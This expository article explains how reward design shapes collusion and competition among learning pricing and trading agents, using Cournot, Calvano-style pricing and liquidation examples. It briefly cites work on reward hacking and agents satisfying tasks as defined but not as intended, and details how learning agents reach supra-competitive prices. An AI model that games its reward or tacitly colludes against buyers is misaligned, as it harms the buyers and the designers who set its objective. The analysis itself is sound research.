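# How reward design shapes cooperation and competition among learning traders in simulated markets

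## Learning traders, their rewards and the benchmarks for their behaviour

Learning traders are computer programs that set prices or place orders in a market and improve by trial and error. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon by 2015. To study how several learning programs interact, researchers let them trade in an artificial market for thousands or millions of rounds and look at where prices end up. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. What such programs learn depends on their reward,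 which is a number each program receives at every step. Each program trains to maximise the total of its rewards.

### One learner, then several

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a trading program) repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. In Murphy's textbook account, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Market simulations usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by δ^t, where δ is the discount factor. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95.

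Most of the pricing experiments use a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one cell for every pair of a state and an action. The number in the cell, Q(state, action), is a running estimate of everything the agent will earn if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After each step the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + δ × highest Q in the next state)

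The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. A seller that picks from 15 prices and remembers its own last price and one rival's faces 225 states, so its table has 3,375 cells. To fill them, the seller must sometimes pick a price at random instead of the one that currently looks best. This exploration typically decreases as training goes on.

With a second learner in the market, each agent's surroundings include the other. The formal object is now a stochastic game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the odds of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions. Agent *i* controls only its own action, so the odds it actually faces are an average over what its rival *j* might do:

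P_i(next state | state, a_i) = Σ over a_j of P(next state | state, a_i, a_j) × π_j(a_j | state)

Here π_j is the rival's policy. While the rival is still learning, π_j keeps changing, and so do the probabilities that agent *i* faces, even though the market's rules stay the same. An estimate of what a price of 1.80 earns, if formed early in training, is therefore based on a policy the rival no longer follows.

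Independent learners each train on their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Q-learning is proven to find the optimal policy for a single agent in a stable environment, given enough exploration. This guarantee does not hold with several learners, so Calvano and colleagues could check only afterwards whether their sellers had settled. Nearly all had, once exploration had almost stopped. Murphy describes a simpler case, in which two agents with two actions each and no memory adjust their policies in tiny steps towards higher expected reward. Their policies may cycle forever, but if they converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Prices that stay above the Nash level therefore require something this case lacks, such as a memory of past prices or errors in the agents' estimates.

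### Reward, payoff rule and intended objective

Game theorists often use "payoff" and "reward" as synonyms. In a simulated market it is better to keep them apart.

The market's payoff rule determines who trades, how much, and at what price. Bichler and colleagues describe two common versions for sellers. Under all-or-nothing demand, the seller with the lowest price serves every buyer, and sellers who tie split the sales. If the sellers have the same costs, competition drives the price down to cost. Under logit demand, the products differ slightly, so a seller who charges a little more keeps some of its buyers, and the competitive price stays above cost. Changing the payoff rule therefore changes the competitive benchmark, even if the programmer leaves every agent's reward function unchanged.

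The programmer chooses the agent's reward. In the pricing literature, it is nearly always the agent's own profit, which *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) defines as price minus cost, multiplied by quantity sold. A programmer could instead reward a seller for its market share, or for its own profit minus half of its rival's. The buyers and the payoff rule would stay the same, but the agent would be trained to pursue a different goal.

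The intended objective is what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the function r*, which ranks outcomes as the designer would, from a proxy r̂, which the agent optimises because r* is too complex to specify exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the common practice of writing a proxy, training an agent, watching what it does, and editing the reward by hand to remove unwanted incentives. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which gathers cases of agents that satisfied the task as defined but not as intended, advises distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

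In a market, more than one party has an intended objective. The owner of a pricing program presumably wants profit, so a program that settles on high prices serves the owner well. But the same program, with the same reward, fails a marketplace operator or regulator who wants low prices for buyers.

### A pricing example

Take two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit, in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

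q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy from neither. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, who rebuilt this market, put the Nash price at about 1.473 and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit at about 1.925. Suppose for a moment that these are the only two prices on offer. Profits per potential buyer, with seller 1's first in each cell, are then:

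| | Seller 2 charges 1.473 | Seller 2 charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1.473** | 0.223, 0.223 | 0.368, 0.118 |
| **Seller 1 charges 1.925** | 0.118, 0.368 | 0.337, 0.337 |

Each seller earns more at the low price whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to charge 1.473. The joint optimum, the pair of strategies with the highest total profit, is for both to charge 1.925. It is not an equilibrium, because either seller could raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.368 by cutting its price alone. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. If the sellers could choose any price, the gain from cutting would be larger, since the best cut, to about 1.66, would earn 0.412.

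Both benchmarks are based on profits, whatever rewards the agents receive. If two sellers each received their joint profit as reward, both would charge 1.925, and neither could raise its reward by cutting its price. They would be in equilibrium in the game defined by their rewards, but their joint profit would be as far above the competitive benchmark as the market allows.

### The collusion index

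Researchers place an outcome between the two benchmarks with a collusion index:

collusion index = (result − Nash result) / (joint optimum − Nash result)

In the example, an average profit of 0.28 per seller gives (0.28 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or 0.5. The formula also works for traders who try to keep a cost down, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative.

The index can be computed on profits or on prices, and the two scales do not match. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, use profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use prices. Profit hardly changes near the joint optimum, so sellers collect most of the available gain well before their prices reach it. If both sellers charge 1.699, halfway between the benchmark prices, they score 0.50 on prices and 0.71 on profits. The trained sellers of Lopes de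 Moraes and De Losso averaged 0.67 on the price scale, which corresponds to a price of 1.775. Two sellers who both charged that price would score about 0.87 on profits, close to the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues reported on the profit scale.

Low values must also be interpreted carefully, because sellers in these simulations choose from a grid of prices that may not include the exact Nash price. Calvano and colleagues note that rounding the Nash price up to the next step on the grid is enough to produce a score of about 0.12.

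### High prices are not yet collusion

A clearly positive index shows that the outcome is supra-competitive, meaning that the agents do better than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Tacit collusion is the narrower case in which the agents sustain such an outcome without communication, through strategies that reward restraint and punish departures from it.

The simplest such strategy is grim trigger. Each seller charges 1.925 for as long as the other does, and after any cut charges 1.473 forever. Sticking to the high price earns 0.337 in every round. The best cut earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in each round after that. Restraint pays if

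0.337 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.412 + δ × 0.223 / (1 − δ)

which holds once δ exceeds roughly 0.4, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues also give. A seller that puts reasonable weight on the future then keeps its price high out of plain self-interest. What was no equilibrium in one round has become an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Sellers can also charge too much because they have learned badly. Conjeaud and colleagues identify at least three phenomena called algorithmic collusion, only one of which involves punishment. In another, each seller estimates demand as if it had no rival, and overprices as a result. In the third, Q-learners without memory drift together onto high prices, which they could not defend by retaliation because they cannot see what the rival did. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly distinguishes sellers that learn tit-for-tat (copying the rival's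 last move) from sellers that make statistical mistakes. Early evidence for the mistakes came from Waltman and Kaymak, who simulated firms that choose quantities in 2008. Calvano and colleagues point out that the firms with no memory and no regard for the future held back output even more than the far-sighted ones, so fear of a price war could not have kept their prices up.

Learning sellers may keep prices high by mistake or because they have learned a working threat to punish price cuts. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but a better learning algorithm would correct the mistake, whereas it might find the threat sooner. Both can occur in a single set of simulations. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of runs. Where no punishment supported the high prices, a profitable deviation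 typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

Researchers use the term "collusion" loosely. Bichler and colleagues apply "algorithmic collusion" to any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being instructed to, and a paper with "collusion" in its title may document only high prices. Researchers dispute whether even the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study had learned to punish, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that they had not.

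### Good teamwork, bad market

In much multi-agent research, cooperation is the goal. When several robots carry a load together and all receive the same reward, whatever helps the team is good and harms no outsider. In zero-sum games such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Sellers in a market fall between these two extremes. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, remarks that collusion would not be a problem if firms were playing a zero-sum game, and would always happen if they were playing a fully cooperative one.

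It is easy to apply the team-game view to a market without noticing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict, for agents with mixed motives, as any outcome that could be improved for some agent without making another worse off. If this definition is applied only to the two sellers, the competitive outcome counts as conflict, since both would earn more at a price of 1.925. The calculation omits the buyers because the simulation represents them only as a demand formula, not as agents.

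Buyers can be included by calculating their surplus, which is what the purchases are worth to them beyond what they pay. For this kind of demand, economists measure it as 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the formula for q₁. When both sellers raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.925, the surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.327 per potential buyer, a loss of 0.388. The sellers together gain 0.229. The remaining 0.159 is the value of sales that no longer take place, as the share of people who buy from neither seller rises from 6% to 27%. Dorner notes that, in general, colluding firms supply less, so their customers lose more than the firms gain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns of this sort of cooperation, which undermines socially useful competition.

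### Other simulated markets

Traders in financial markets face the same temptation in other forms. A fund that has to sell a large block of shares by a deadline pushes the price down with each sale. The standard measure of this loss is implementation shortfall, the value of the position at the starting price minus the cash obtained by selling it. If two funds are selling the same share, each one's sales lower the price the other gets, so both have a reason to sell early. Together they would lose less by selling more slowly, but buyers would pay more.

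Market makers, also called dealers, are closer to the sellers in the example. A market maker quotes one price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference, called the spread. Customers go to the better quote, so competition narrows the spread. Dealers who refrain from competing charge customers a little more on every trade.

Informed speculators know something about an asset's value that its price does not yet reflect. Trading aggressively on that knowledge moves the price towards the true value and uses up their advantage. Several speculators with the same information would therefore earn more in total if they all traded less aggressively, but the uninformed traders on the other side would lose more to them, and the price would take longer to become accurate.

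## What happens when a rival's profit enters the reward

In all of these markets, one trader's prices or orders also change what the others earn, and an own-profit reward takes no account of this. A designer can include the effect by adding some multiple k of the rival's profit:

reward = own profit + k × rival's profit

Suppose each agent's reward is its own profit plus k times its rival's profit. Setting k = 0 gives the own-profit reward, and k = 1 gives a shared reward, in which both agents receive their combined profit. A negative k gives a relative reward, and at k = −1 the agent trains to maximise its own profit minus its rival's.

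### Two sellers who choose quantities

The effect of k is easiest to calculate in the Cournot duopoly, a standard model in which two firms sell the same product and choose how much to sell instead of what to charge. The price then adjusts until buyers take everything. Suppose price minus unit cost is 120 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' quantities.

When agent 1 sells one more unit, it earns the current margin of 120 − q₁ − q₂ on that unit. But the extra unit also lowers the price by 1, so agent 1 loses q₁ on the rest of its sales and its rival loses q₂. The reward counts the rival's loss k times. Agent 1 therefore does best where

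(120 − q₁ − q₂) − q₁ − k × q₂ = 0, which gives q₁ = (120 − (1 + k) × q₂) / 2

If both agents have the same k and sell the same amount, each sells 120/(3 + k). For this kind of demand, buyers' surplus is half the square of the total quantity.

| k | Each agent sells | Price minus cost | Profit of each agent | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
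| −1/3 | 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 4,050 |
| −1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 |

At k = 1 the agents reach the monopoly outcome. Their combined profit is 400 higher than at k = 0, and buyers are 1,400 worse off. At k = 0.5 each agent already earns about 1,763, which corresponds to 0.82 on a profit-based collusion index.

With a shared reward, any division of the 60 units between the two agents is an equilibrium, because the reward depends only on the total they sell. Even if one agent sold all 60 units and the other none, neither could raise its reward by changing its quantity.

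At k = −1, the agent's best quantity is 60 whatever the rival does. If the rival sells 40, the agent earns 1,600 by also selling 40, but only 1,200 by selling 60. Selling 60 also cuts the rival's profit from 1,600 to 800, so the agent gives up 400 to reduce the rival's profit by 800. When both agents sell 60, the margin falls to zero. Below −1 they sell at a loss. At k = −1.5, for example, each sells 80 units at 40 below cost. The rival-loss reward in some market-maker experiments goes further and leaves out the agent's own profit.

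With n agents, each of which adds k times the profit of every rival, the quantity per agent becomes

120 / (n + 1 + k × (n − 1))

and the price equals cost when k = −1/(n − 1). For five sellers that is −1/4. Each agent's reward is then its own profit minus the average profit of its rivals. An extra unit hurts the agent's existing sales exactly as much as it hurts the average rival's, the two effects cancel, and the agent keeps expanding for as long as there is any margin left. A designer who kept k = −1 while adding a third seller would overshoot badly, because each agent would still sell 60 and the price would fall to 60 below cost.

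### When each owner chooses the weight

For a marketplace operator who wants low prices, k = −1/(n − 1) looks like a good choice. But the agent's owner usually sets the reward, and because the owner wants true profit, k = 0 might seem the right choice.

That is wrong in the Cournot example. If owner 2 leaves k at 0, owner 1 can set k = −1. Agent 1 then sells 60 whatever agent 2 does, agent 2's best reply is to cut its sales to 30, and the margin is 30. Owner 1 earns 1,800 instead of 1,600, while owner 2 earns only 900. Selling 60 would reduce owner 1's profit if agent 2 didn't cut its sales, but the cut raises the margin enough to more than make up for this.

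Owner 2 has the same incentive. Agent 2 sells (120 − (1 + k₂) × q₁)/2, and by varying k₁, owner 1 can move its own agent to any point along this line. Its true profit at each point is

q₁ × (60 − q₁ × (1 − k₂)/2)

which is highest at q₁ = 60/(1 − k₂). If both owners choose the same k, this has to equal 120/(3 + k), so k = −1/3. Each agent sells 45 and earns 1,350, less than the 1,600 both owners would have earned had neither touched the reward. Buyers gain 850. With perfectly identical products there are lopsided equilibria too (k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0 is one), but total sales are 90 in all of them, so buyers pay the same price.

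Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987) studied it in firms whose owners pay human managers for something other than pure profit. In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner rewards a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Under quantity competition, both owners add a bonus for sales, and both earn less than if they had rewarded profit alone. With the numbers used here, each firm would sell 48 units and earn 1,152. The distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows.

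*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) models rewards that include a rival's profit. The firms' products may differ, and a number z between 0 and 1 measures how readily buyers switch between them. Owners of quantity-setting firms give the rival's profit a weight of k = −z/(2 + z), which approaches −1/3 as the products become alike.

A distorted reward helps its owner only if the rival responds to it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, but argue that repeated play would reveal them anyway. Learning agents need only the repeated play. A program that repeatedly faces a rival who sells 60 can learn to sell 30 without seeing the rival's reward function.

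When firms set prices, the sign of k reverses. A seller whose rival charges more usually does best to raise its own price as well, so an owner now gains by making its agent less aggressive. In Miller and Pazgal's illustration, each firm has no costs and sells 1 − own price + z × rival's price. For z = 0.5, their formulas give:

| | k that owners choose | Price at k = 0 | Price at chosen k | Profit at k = 0 | Profit at chosen k |
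|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms set quantities | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.480 | 0.469 |
| Firms set prices | +0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.469 |

Quantity competition and price competition end at the same prices. Under quantity competition, owners' freedom to alter the reward lowers prices, so owners lose and buyers gain. Under price competition, it raises prices, so owners gain and buyers lose. The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues set prices, so by this logic their owners would have reason to add some of the rival's profit to the reward. Fershtman and Judd excluded such rewards from their model, partly because paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal.

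### Misleading one's own agent

Most users of a trading or bidding program never write its reward function. They enter a few facts, such as their production cost or what a sale is worth to them, and the program trades or bids for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, asked whether users should enter these facts truthfully. Their agents minimise regret, so in the long run each does about as well as the best single action would have done against the rivals' actual play. The agents are not designed to punish or reward one another.

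In their Cournot example, the price is 1 minus the total quantity and each firm's true cost is 1/2. If both users report this cost, each earns 1/36. If only one user reports 3/8 instead, that user earns 1/32, because their agent sells more and the other agent sells less. In equilibrium both users report 2/5, both agents sell more than they would under truthful reports, and each user earns 1/50. Rescaled to the 120 example, these profits are 1,600, 1,800 and 1,152.

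The last figure matches Fershtman and Judd's because a manager with a bonus for sales behaves exactly like one who believes costs are lower. Owners earn less this way than the 1,350 they get when they choose k. An agent with a false cost still cuts its sales by half a unit for every unit its rival adds, so the rival's owner gains by making the rival sell more. An agent with k = −1/3 cuts only a third of a unit, so the rival's owner has less to gain.

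Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in such two-firm markets misreporting never raises the price. Truthful reports are stable only if one firm sells nothing anyway or both have zero costs. Misreporting does not always hurt the users, since a firm with much lower costs can profit by reporting a cost so low that it drives its rival out. In a different game, where one player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does, misreporting leaves both users better off than truthful reports would. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, each user can gain by misreporting if the other is truthful, but in equilibrium both get what they would have got by reporting truthfully.

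### Trading shares of reward

If each agent gives a share s of its profit to the other and keeps the rest, its reward is (1 − s) × own profit + s × rival's profit. Dividing by 1 − s changes only the scale of the reward, so this is equivalent to own profit + k × rival's profit, with k = s/(1 − s). A 50% share gives k = 1, and a 10% share gives k = 1/9.

Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tried this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Any share above a third makes cooperation the better action whatever the other agent does. The experiments differed in who decided on the share:

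| Arrangement | Total reward the agents learned to earn |
|---|---|
| No shares | −4 (both defect) |
| Equal split, imposed from outside | −2 (both cooperate) |
| Split only in rounds where both agents choose it | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in steps of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in steps of 10% | −2 |

The optional split failed because an agent could do best by defecting and declining to share. Trading worked because a completed trade carried over into later rounds, but the agents learned slowly, and with 50% steps they first drifted towards mutual defection. Shares also helped in a game where one agent must clean a river so that apples grow elsewhere. With two agents and an imposed equal split, one cleaned and the other harvested. The agents also divided the work when they chose the split themselves, though Kölle and colleagues could not tell whether the result was stable.

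Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) generalize such schemes in *Stochastic Market Games* by adding trading actions and a rule for redistributing rewards to a stochastic game. In a shareholder market, an agent buys a lasting claim on part of another's reward. In an action market, it offers a payment due only if the other agent takes a particular action. In the prisoner's dilemma, an action market brought independent Q-learners to full cooperation after about 500 steps, but only when the price was negative. A negative price meant that the agent taking the action had to pay, so each agent could in effect fine the other for defecting. In two larger games with 8 and 16 agents, total rewards were highest with one of the two markets in place.

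In one of those games, called Refinery, some agents can either consume a raw resource for a tiny reward or refine it for others, who value it far more. Sharing rewards leads these agents to refine more, which increases the supply. Sellers who share rewards, by contrast, sell less, as at k = 1 in the Cournot example.

In the two-price table for Calvano and colleagues' market (1.473 or 1.925), each seller's best price depends on how much weight its reward gives the rival's profit. Below about 12%, the low price remains each seller's best choice. Above about 42%, the high price is best whatever the rival does. In between, each seller does best to match the other, so it is an equilibrium for both to charge the low price or for both to charge the high price.

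Owners may also arrange such transfers themselves, without a designer. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) lets each owner commit its agent to paying other agents based on their actions. In a wide range of games, at least one owner gains by starting to pay, so a market without payments is unstable. In any two-player game, equilibrium payments leave neither player worse off than without payments.

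In an auction, the bidders are the players and the seller is the outsider. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The agent owner who values the item most can promise every rival a tiny sum for bidding zero, and commit to paying out a huge sum if their own agent bids anything other than its true value. Rivals then cannot win at a profit, so their agents learn to take the tiny payment, and the seller's revenue falls to zero. Revenue also falls in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid. If two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, the seller would normally receive about 0.5. Payments between the bidders cut this to less than 0.19, according to formulas that Kolumbus and colleagues derive.

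These results point in the opposite direction from the Cournot example, where owners could change only their own agent's reward and ended up selling more. Owners who can pay each other's agents can use those payments to reduce competition.

### Changes that leave the equilibria alone

Multiplying an agent's entire reward by a positive number, or adding a constant, does not change how the agent ranks its strategies, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. The same is true of subtracting something the agent cannot influence, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves for agents with a common reward. For example, a fund's best strategy stays the same if its reward subtracts the return on an index that its own trades do not move. Subtracting a rival's profit can change the best strategy, because the agent's own sales lower that profit.

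Programmers often want to give a slow learner hints, and potential-based shaping lets them do so safely. The programmer assigns a number Φ to every state, and the agent receives an extra reward of δ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where δ is the discount factor.

Suppose a programmer sets Φ to 1 when both sellers charged the high price in the last round and to 0 otherwise, with δ = 0.95. The hint then adds 0.95 to a seller's reward for entering the high-price state, subtracts 0.05 for each further round there, and subtracts 1 for leaving. If the seller leaves in the round after it enters, the penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.95 and cancels the bonus. If it stays forever, the discounted penalties of 0.05 also sum to 0.95, so the hint adds nothing to the seller's total discounted reward in either case.

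Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that shaping of this form preserves every Nash equilibrium and creates no new ones. Any other extra reward that depends only on the old and new states changes the equilibria of at least one game. Adding k times a rival's profit alters the game, and Garrido-Merchán argues that researchers who use such rewards must report them as a new problem, not as a faster way to solve the old one.

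Shaping that preserves the set of equilibria may still affect which one the agents learn. The repeated pricing game has many equilibria, including charging the competitive price in every round and sustaining the high price with grim trigger. As Lu and colleagues note, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping affects a Q-learner in the same way as changing the initial values in its Q-table. The potential in the example above is equivalent to starting with high estimates for the high-price state, which could lead the agents to explore it early. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-player example with two equilibria, where learners that take only improving steps stop at one or the other depending on where they started.

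*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed shaping function may lead agents to a less desirable equilibrium and proposes that a designer choose the function to maximise a measure of efficiency. If that measure covers only the sellers, it will favour high prices.

Rescaling the reward can also affect learning. For an agent that adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its reward fastest, doubling the reward doubles the size of each step, just as doubling the learning rate would. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies owners who choose only the learning rate and leave the reward unchanged. The sellers choose between a high and a low price in a prisoner's dilemma and always end up at the low price.

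Each owner wants the fastest possible learner if a price cut gains more against a high-price rival than against a low-price one. In the opposite case, which includes the two-price table above, a seller that cuts its price quickly also speeds up its rival's cuts. In one numerical example, the best reply to a rival with a learning rate of 1 is a rate of about 0.91. For some payoffs, both owners choose slow learners in equilibrium, and buyers pay the high price for longer before competition lowers it.

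## Selling a large position under shared, separate and relative rewards

In the Cournot example, the weight on a rival's profit changed how much each firm sold. A fund that has to sell a block of shares by a deadline can choose only when to sell them. When two such funds are selling the same stock, the weight each agent's reward puts on the rival's cost determines how strongly each tries to sell before the other.

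### How selling moves the price

Most simulations of this problem build on a model that Almgren and Chriss published in 2001 for a single trader, who must sell a fixed number of shares over a fixed number of periods. Each sale affects the price in two ways. Temporary impact lowers the price of that sale only. The trader uses up the best buy orders first and has to accept worse ones for the rest, but by the next period new orders have arrived. Permanent impact lowers the price in all later periods too, for example because other traders take heavy selling as a sign that the share is worth less. In a simple version with two sellers,

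price received now = current price − a × own sale

next price = current price − b × total sales + random change

where a measures temporary and b permanent impact.

Selling twice as much in one period doubles the fall in price and applies it to twice as many shares, so the cost of temporary impact grows with the square of the amount sold. A lone trader who does not mind risk therefore sells the same amount in every period. A trader who dislikes risk sells faster, because the price may move randomly before the shares are sold.

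A rival seller gives a trader another reason to sell quickly, because the permanent impact of the rival's sales lowers the price of everything the trader still holds. When both sell quickly, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both lose more money to temporary impact.

### Two traders, two periods

Suppose two traders each have one unit to sell over two periods, with a = 2, b = 1 and no random changes. If trader 1 sells x in the first period and trader 2 sells y, trader 1's implementation shortfall is

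2x² + 2(1 − x)² + (1 − x)(x + y)

The first two terms are temporary impact. The last is permanent impact, because the remaining 1 − x units sell at a price that has already fallen by x + y.

If trader 1 sells slightly more in the first period, its own cost changes at the rate 6x − 3 − y and trader 2's cost rises at the rate 1 − y. An agent that counts the rival's cost k times as heavily as its own therefore does best where

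6x − 3 − y + k × (1 − y) = 0

and if both agents have the same k, each sells (3 − k)/(5 − k) in the first period.

| Reward | Sold first | Cost per trader | Fall in price after the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (k = 1) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Own cost (k = 0) | 0.60 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Own cost minus rival's (k = −1) | 0.667 | 1.556 | 1.33 |

The joint optimum is for both traders to sell in two equal halves. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a trader who raises the share it sells first from 0.50 to 0.58 saves about 0.02, while adding 0.04 to the other's cost. At k = −1, the agent's best choice is to sell two thirds immediately, regardless of how much the rival sells.

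The differences in cost are small. Cooperation saves each trader 1.3% compared with the own-cost reward, because both traders must sell their whole unit and the price ends up 2 lower in every case. Detecting an effect of this size requires quite precise cost measurements.

Buyers are on the other side of every trade, so they gain the amount of the sellers' shortfall. The two sellers' combined shortfall is 3.00 under the shared reward, 3.04 under the own-cost reward and 3.11 under the relative reward. The price also takes longer to reach its final level when the sellers cooperate. After the first period, it has completed half of its fall under the shared reward and two thirds under the relative reward.

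Whether a designer should want the shared reward depends on who owns the agents. A firm that splits one large order between two of its own traders wants the lowest total cost. If the traders belong to competing funds, the same reward makes them coordinate against the buyers. Owners who choose k for themselves would make their agents partly cooperative. As with sellers who set prices, a trader here does best to follow its rival in selling faster or slower, so each owner gains by making its agent a little more cooperative. In this game both owners would choose k = 0.2, and each would pay 1.514.

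### An experiment that varied the reward

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis* (Bao and Liu, 2019) describes an early experiment in which two agents sold the same stock under different rewards. Each agent had 500,000 shares, initially worth $50 each, and could sell once a day for 60 days. It observed recent price changes, the number of days left and its own remaining shares, but not its rival's. One neural network set the fraction of remaining shares to sell, and a second estimated how good that decision was. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, each a complete 60-day sale.

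All the rewards were based on a quantity U, which is the expected shortfall from selling the remaining shares in the best possible way, plus a penalty for risk. Under the own-cost reward, an agent received each day the proportional fall in its U:

r = (U today − U tomorrow) / U today

Under the shared reward, both agents received the average of their two values of r. Under the relative reward, the agent with the higher r that day kept it, and the other received its own r minus the higher one.

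| Reward | Daily reward of agent 1 | Daily reward of agent 2 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost | r₁ | r₂ | Baseline |
| Shared | (r₁ + r₂)/2 | (r₁ + r₂)/2 | About the same |
| Relative, when r₁ is higher | r₁ | r₂ − r₁ | About twice the baseline |

With the relative reward, both agents were selling at low and roughly equal cost after 1,500 episodes. Within another 500 episodes, one had learned to outperform the other, and total shortfall had risen sharply. By the end of training, one agent was selling its whole position on the first day, and both had higher costs than under the own-cost reward. Bao and Liu concluded that neither agent won this competition, and that cooperation was no better than independent training.

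The relative reward also raised costs in the two-period game, but by only 2.3%. The harm is far larger here because a 60-day horizon allows much more waste. Bao and Liu intended a sale of 50,000 shares, or 1% of daily trading volume, to lower the price received by 12.5 cents. At that rate, selling 500,000 shares in one day would cost $625,000 in temporary impact, compared with about $31,000 if the agent sold equal amounts over 20 days.

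### What the experiment could detect

The finding that cooperation does not help is weaker than it looks. Bao and Liu report that even their best result was roughly 20% above the Almgren-Chriss optimum. That error is about fifteen times the saving from cooperation in the two-period game. The saving could be larger in their market, but agents this far from the optimum could easily miss a gain of a few percent.

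The reward formula raises a more basic doubt because U, as printed, depends only on the agent's own remaining shares and the time left. The own-cost reward therefore leaves out the harm that the two sellers' trades do to each other. Averaging the two rewards adds a term that the agent can hardly influence except by moving a price that its rival observes. As the previous section explained, adding something an agent cannot influence leaves its best strategy unchanged. If the program followed the printed formula, the shared reward was unlikely to make a difference.

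It is also unclear how much the agents affected each other's prices. Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash Equilibrium in a Two-Player Optimal Execution Game*, object that the model does not base permanent impact on the traders' combined sales, and the printed price equation does contain only one trader's sales. Another of Bao and Liu's results fits this objection. One agent selling a million shares had a higher shortfall than two agents selling 300,000 and 700,000 shares had together. If every sale had moved the price equally for everyone, the lone agent could have copied the pair's combined schedule and had the same shortfall. Some of the impact must therefore have affected only the trader who caused it.

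The own-cost reward is an odd measure of cost. Without the division by today's U, the daily rewards would add up to the same total for every schedule that sells all the shares. The division makes the total depend on the schedule, but it favours selling quickly. An agent that sold 90% of its remaining shares every day would receive a reward of about 0.9 or more each day, even though it would sell most of its position on the first day. An agent with this reward and no competitor took about 20 days instead, so either the program differed from the printed formula or the agent did not fully maximise its reward.

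The relative reward also encourages early selling because it compares the agents day by day. Suppose one agent's own rewards on two successive days are 1 and 0, while the other's are 0.5 and 0.5. Their totals are equal, so a reward based on the difference in totals would give both agents zero. Under Bao and Liu's rule, the first agent keeps 1 and then loses 0.5, for a total of 0.5. The second loses 0.5 and then keeps 0.5, for a total of zero. The agent that collects its reward earlier ends up with more. The rule as printed also makes agent 2 the winner of every tie, so it treats the two agents slightly differently. The experiment tested only this daily comparison, and other relative rewards might do less damage.

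Even without the relative reward, one agent learned to sell much too fast. Bao and Liu's agent would take about 20 days to sell its position on its own, but alongside a competitor that sold at a steady pace, it learned to sell everything within two days. They interpret this as leaving the competitor to bear the fall in price. But if the agent sold half its position each day, temporary impact alone would cost it about $312,000. Selling the competitor's entire position would lower the price by only 12.5 cents, or $62,500 on the agent's 500,000 shares. Risk aversion does not explain the rush either, because the agent's 20-day schedule already took it into account. The agent had probably learned badly, and the same may be true of the agent that sold everything on the first day under the relative reward.

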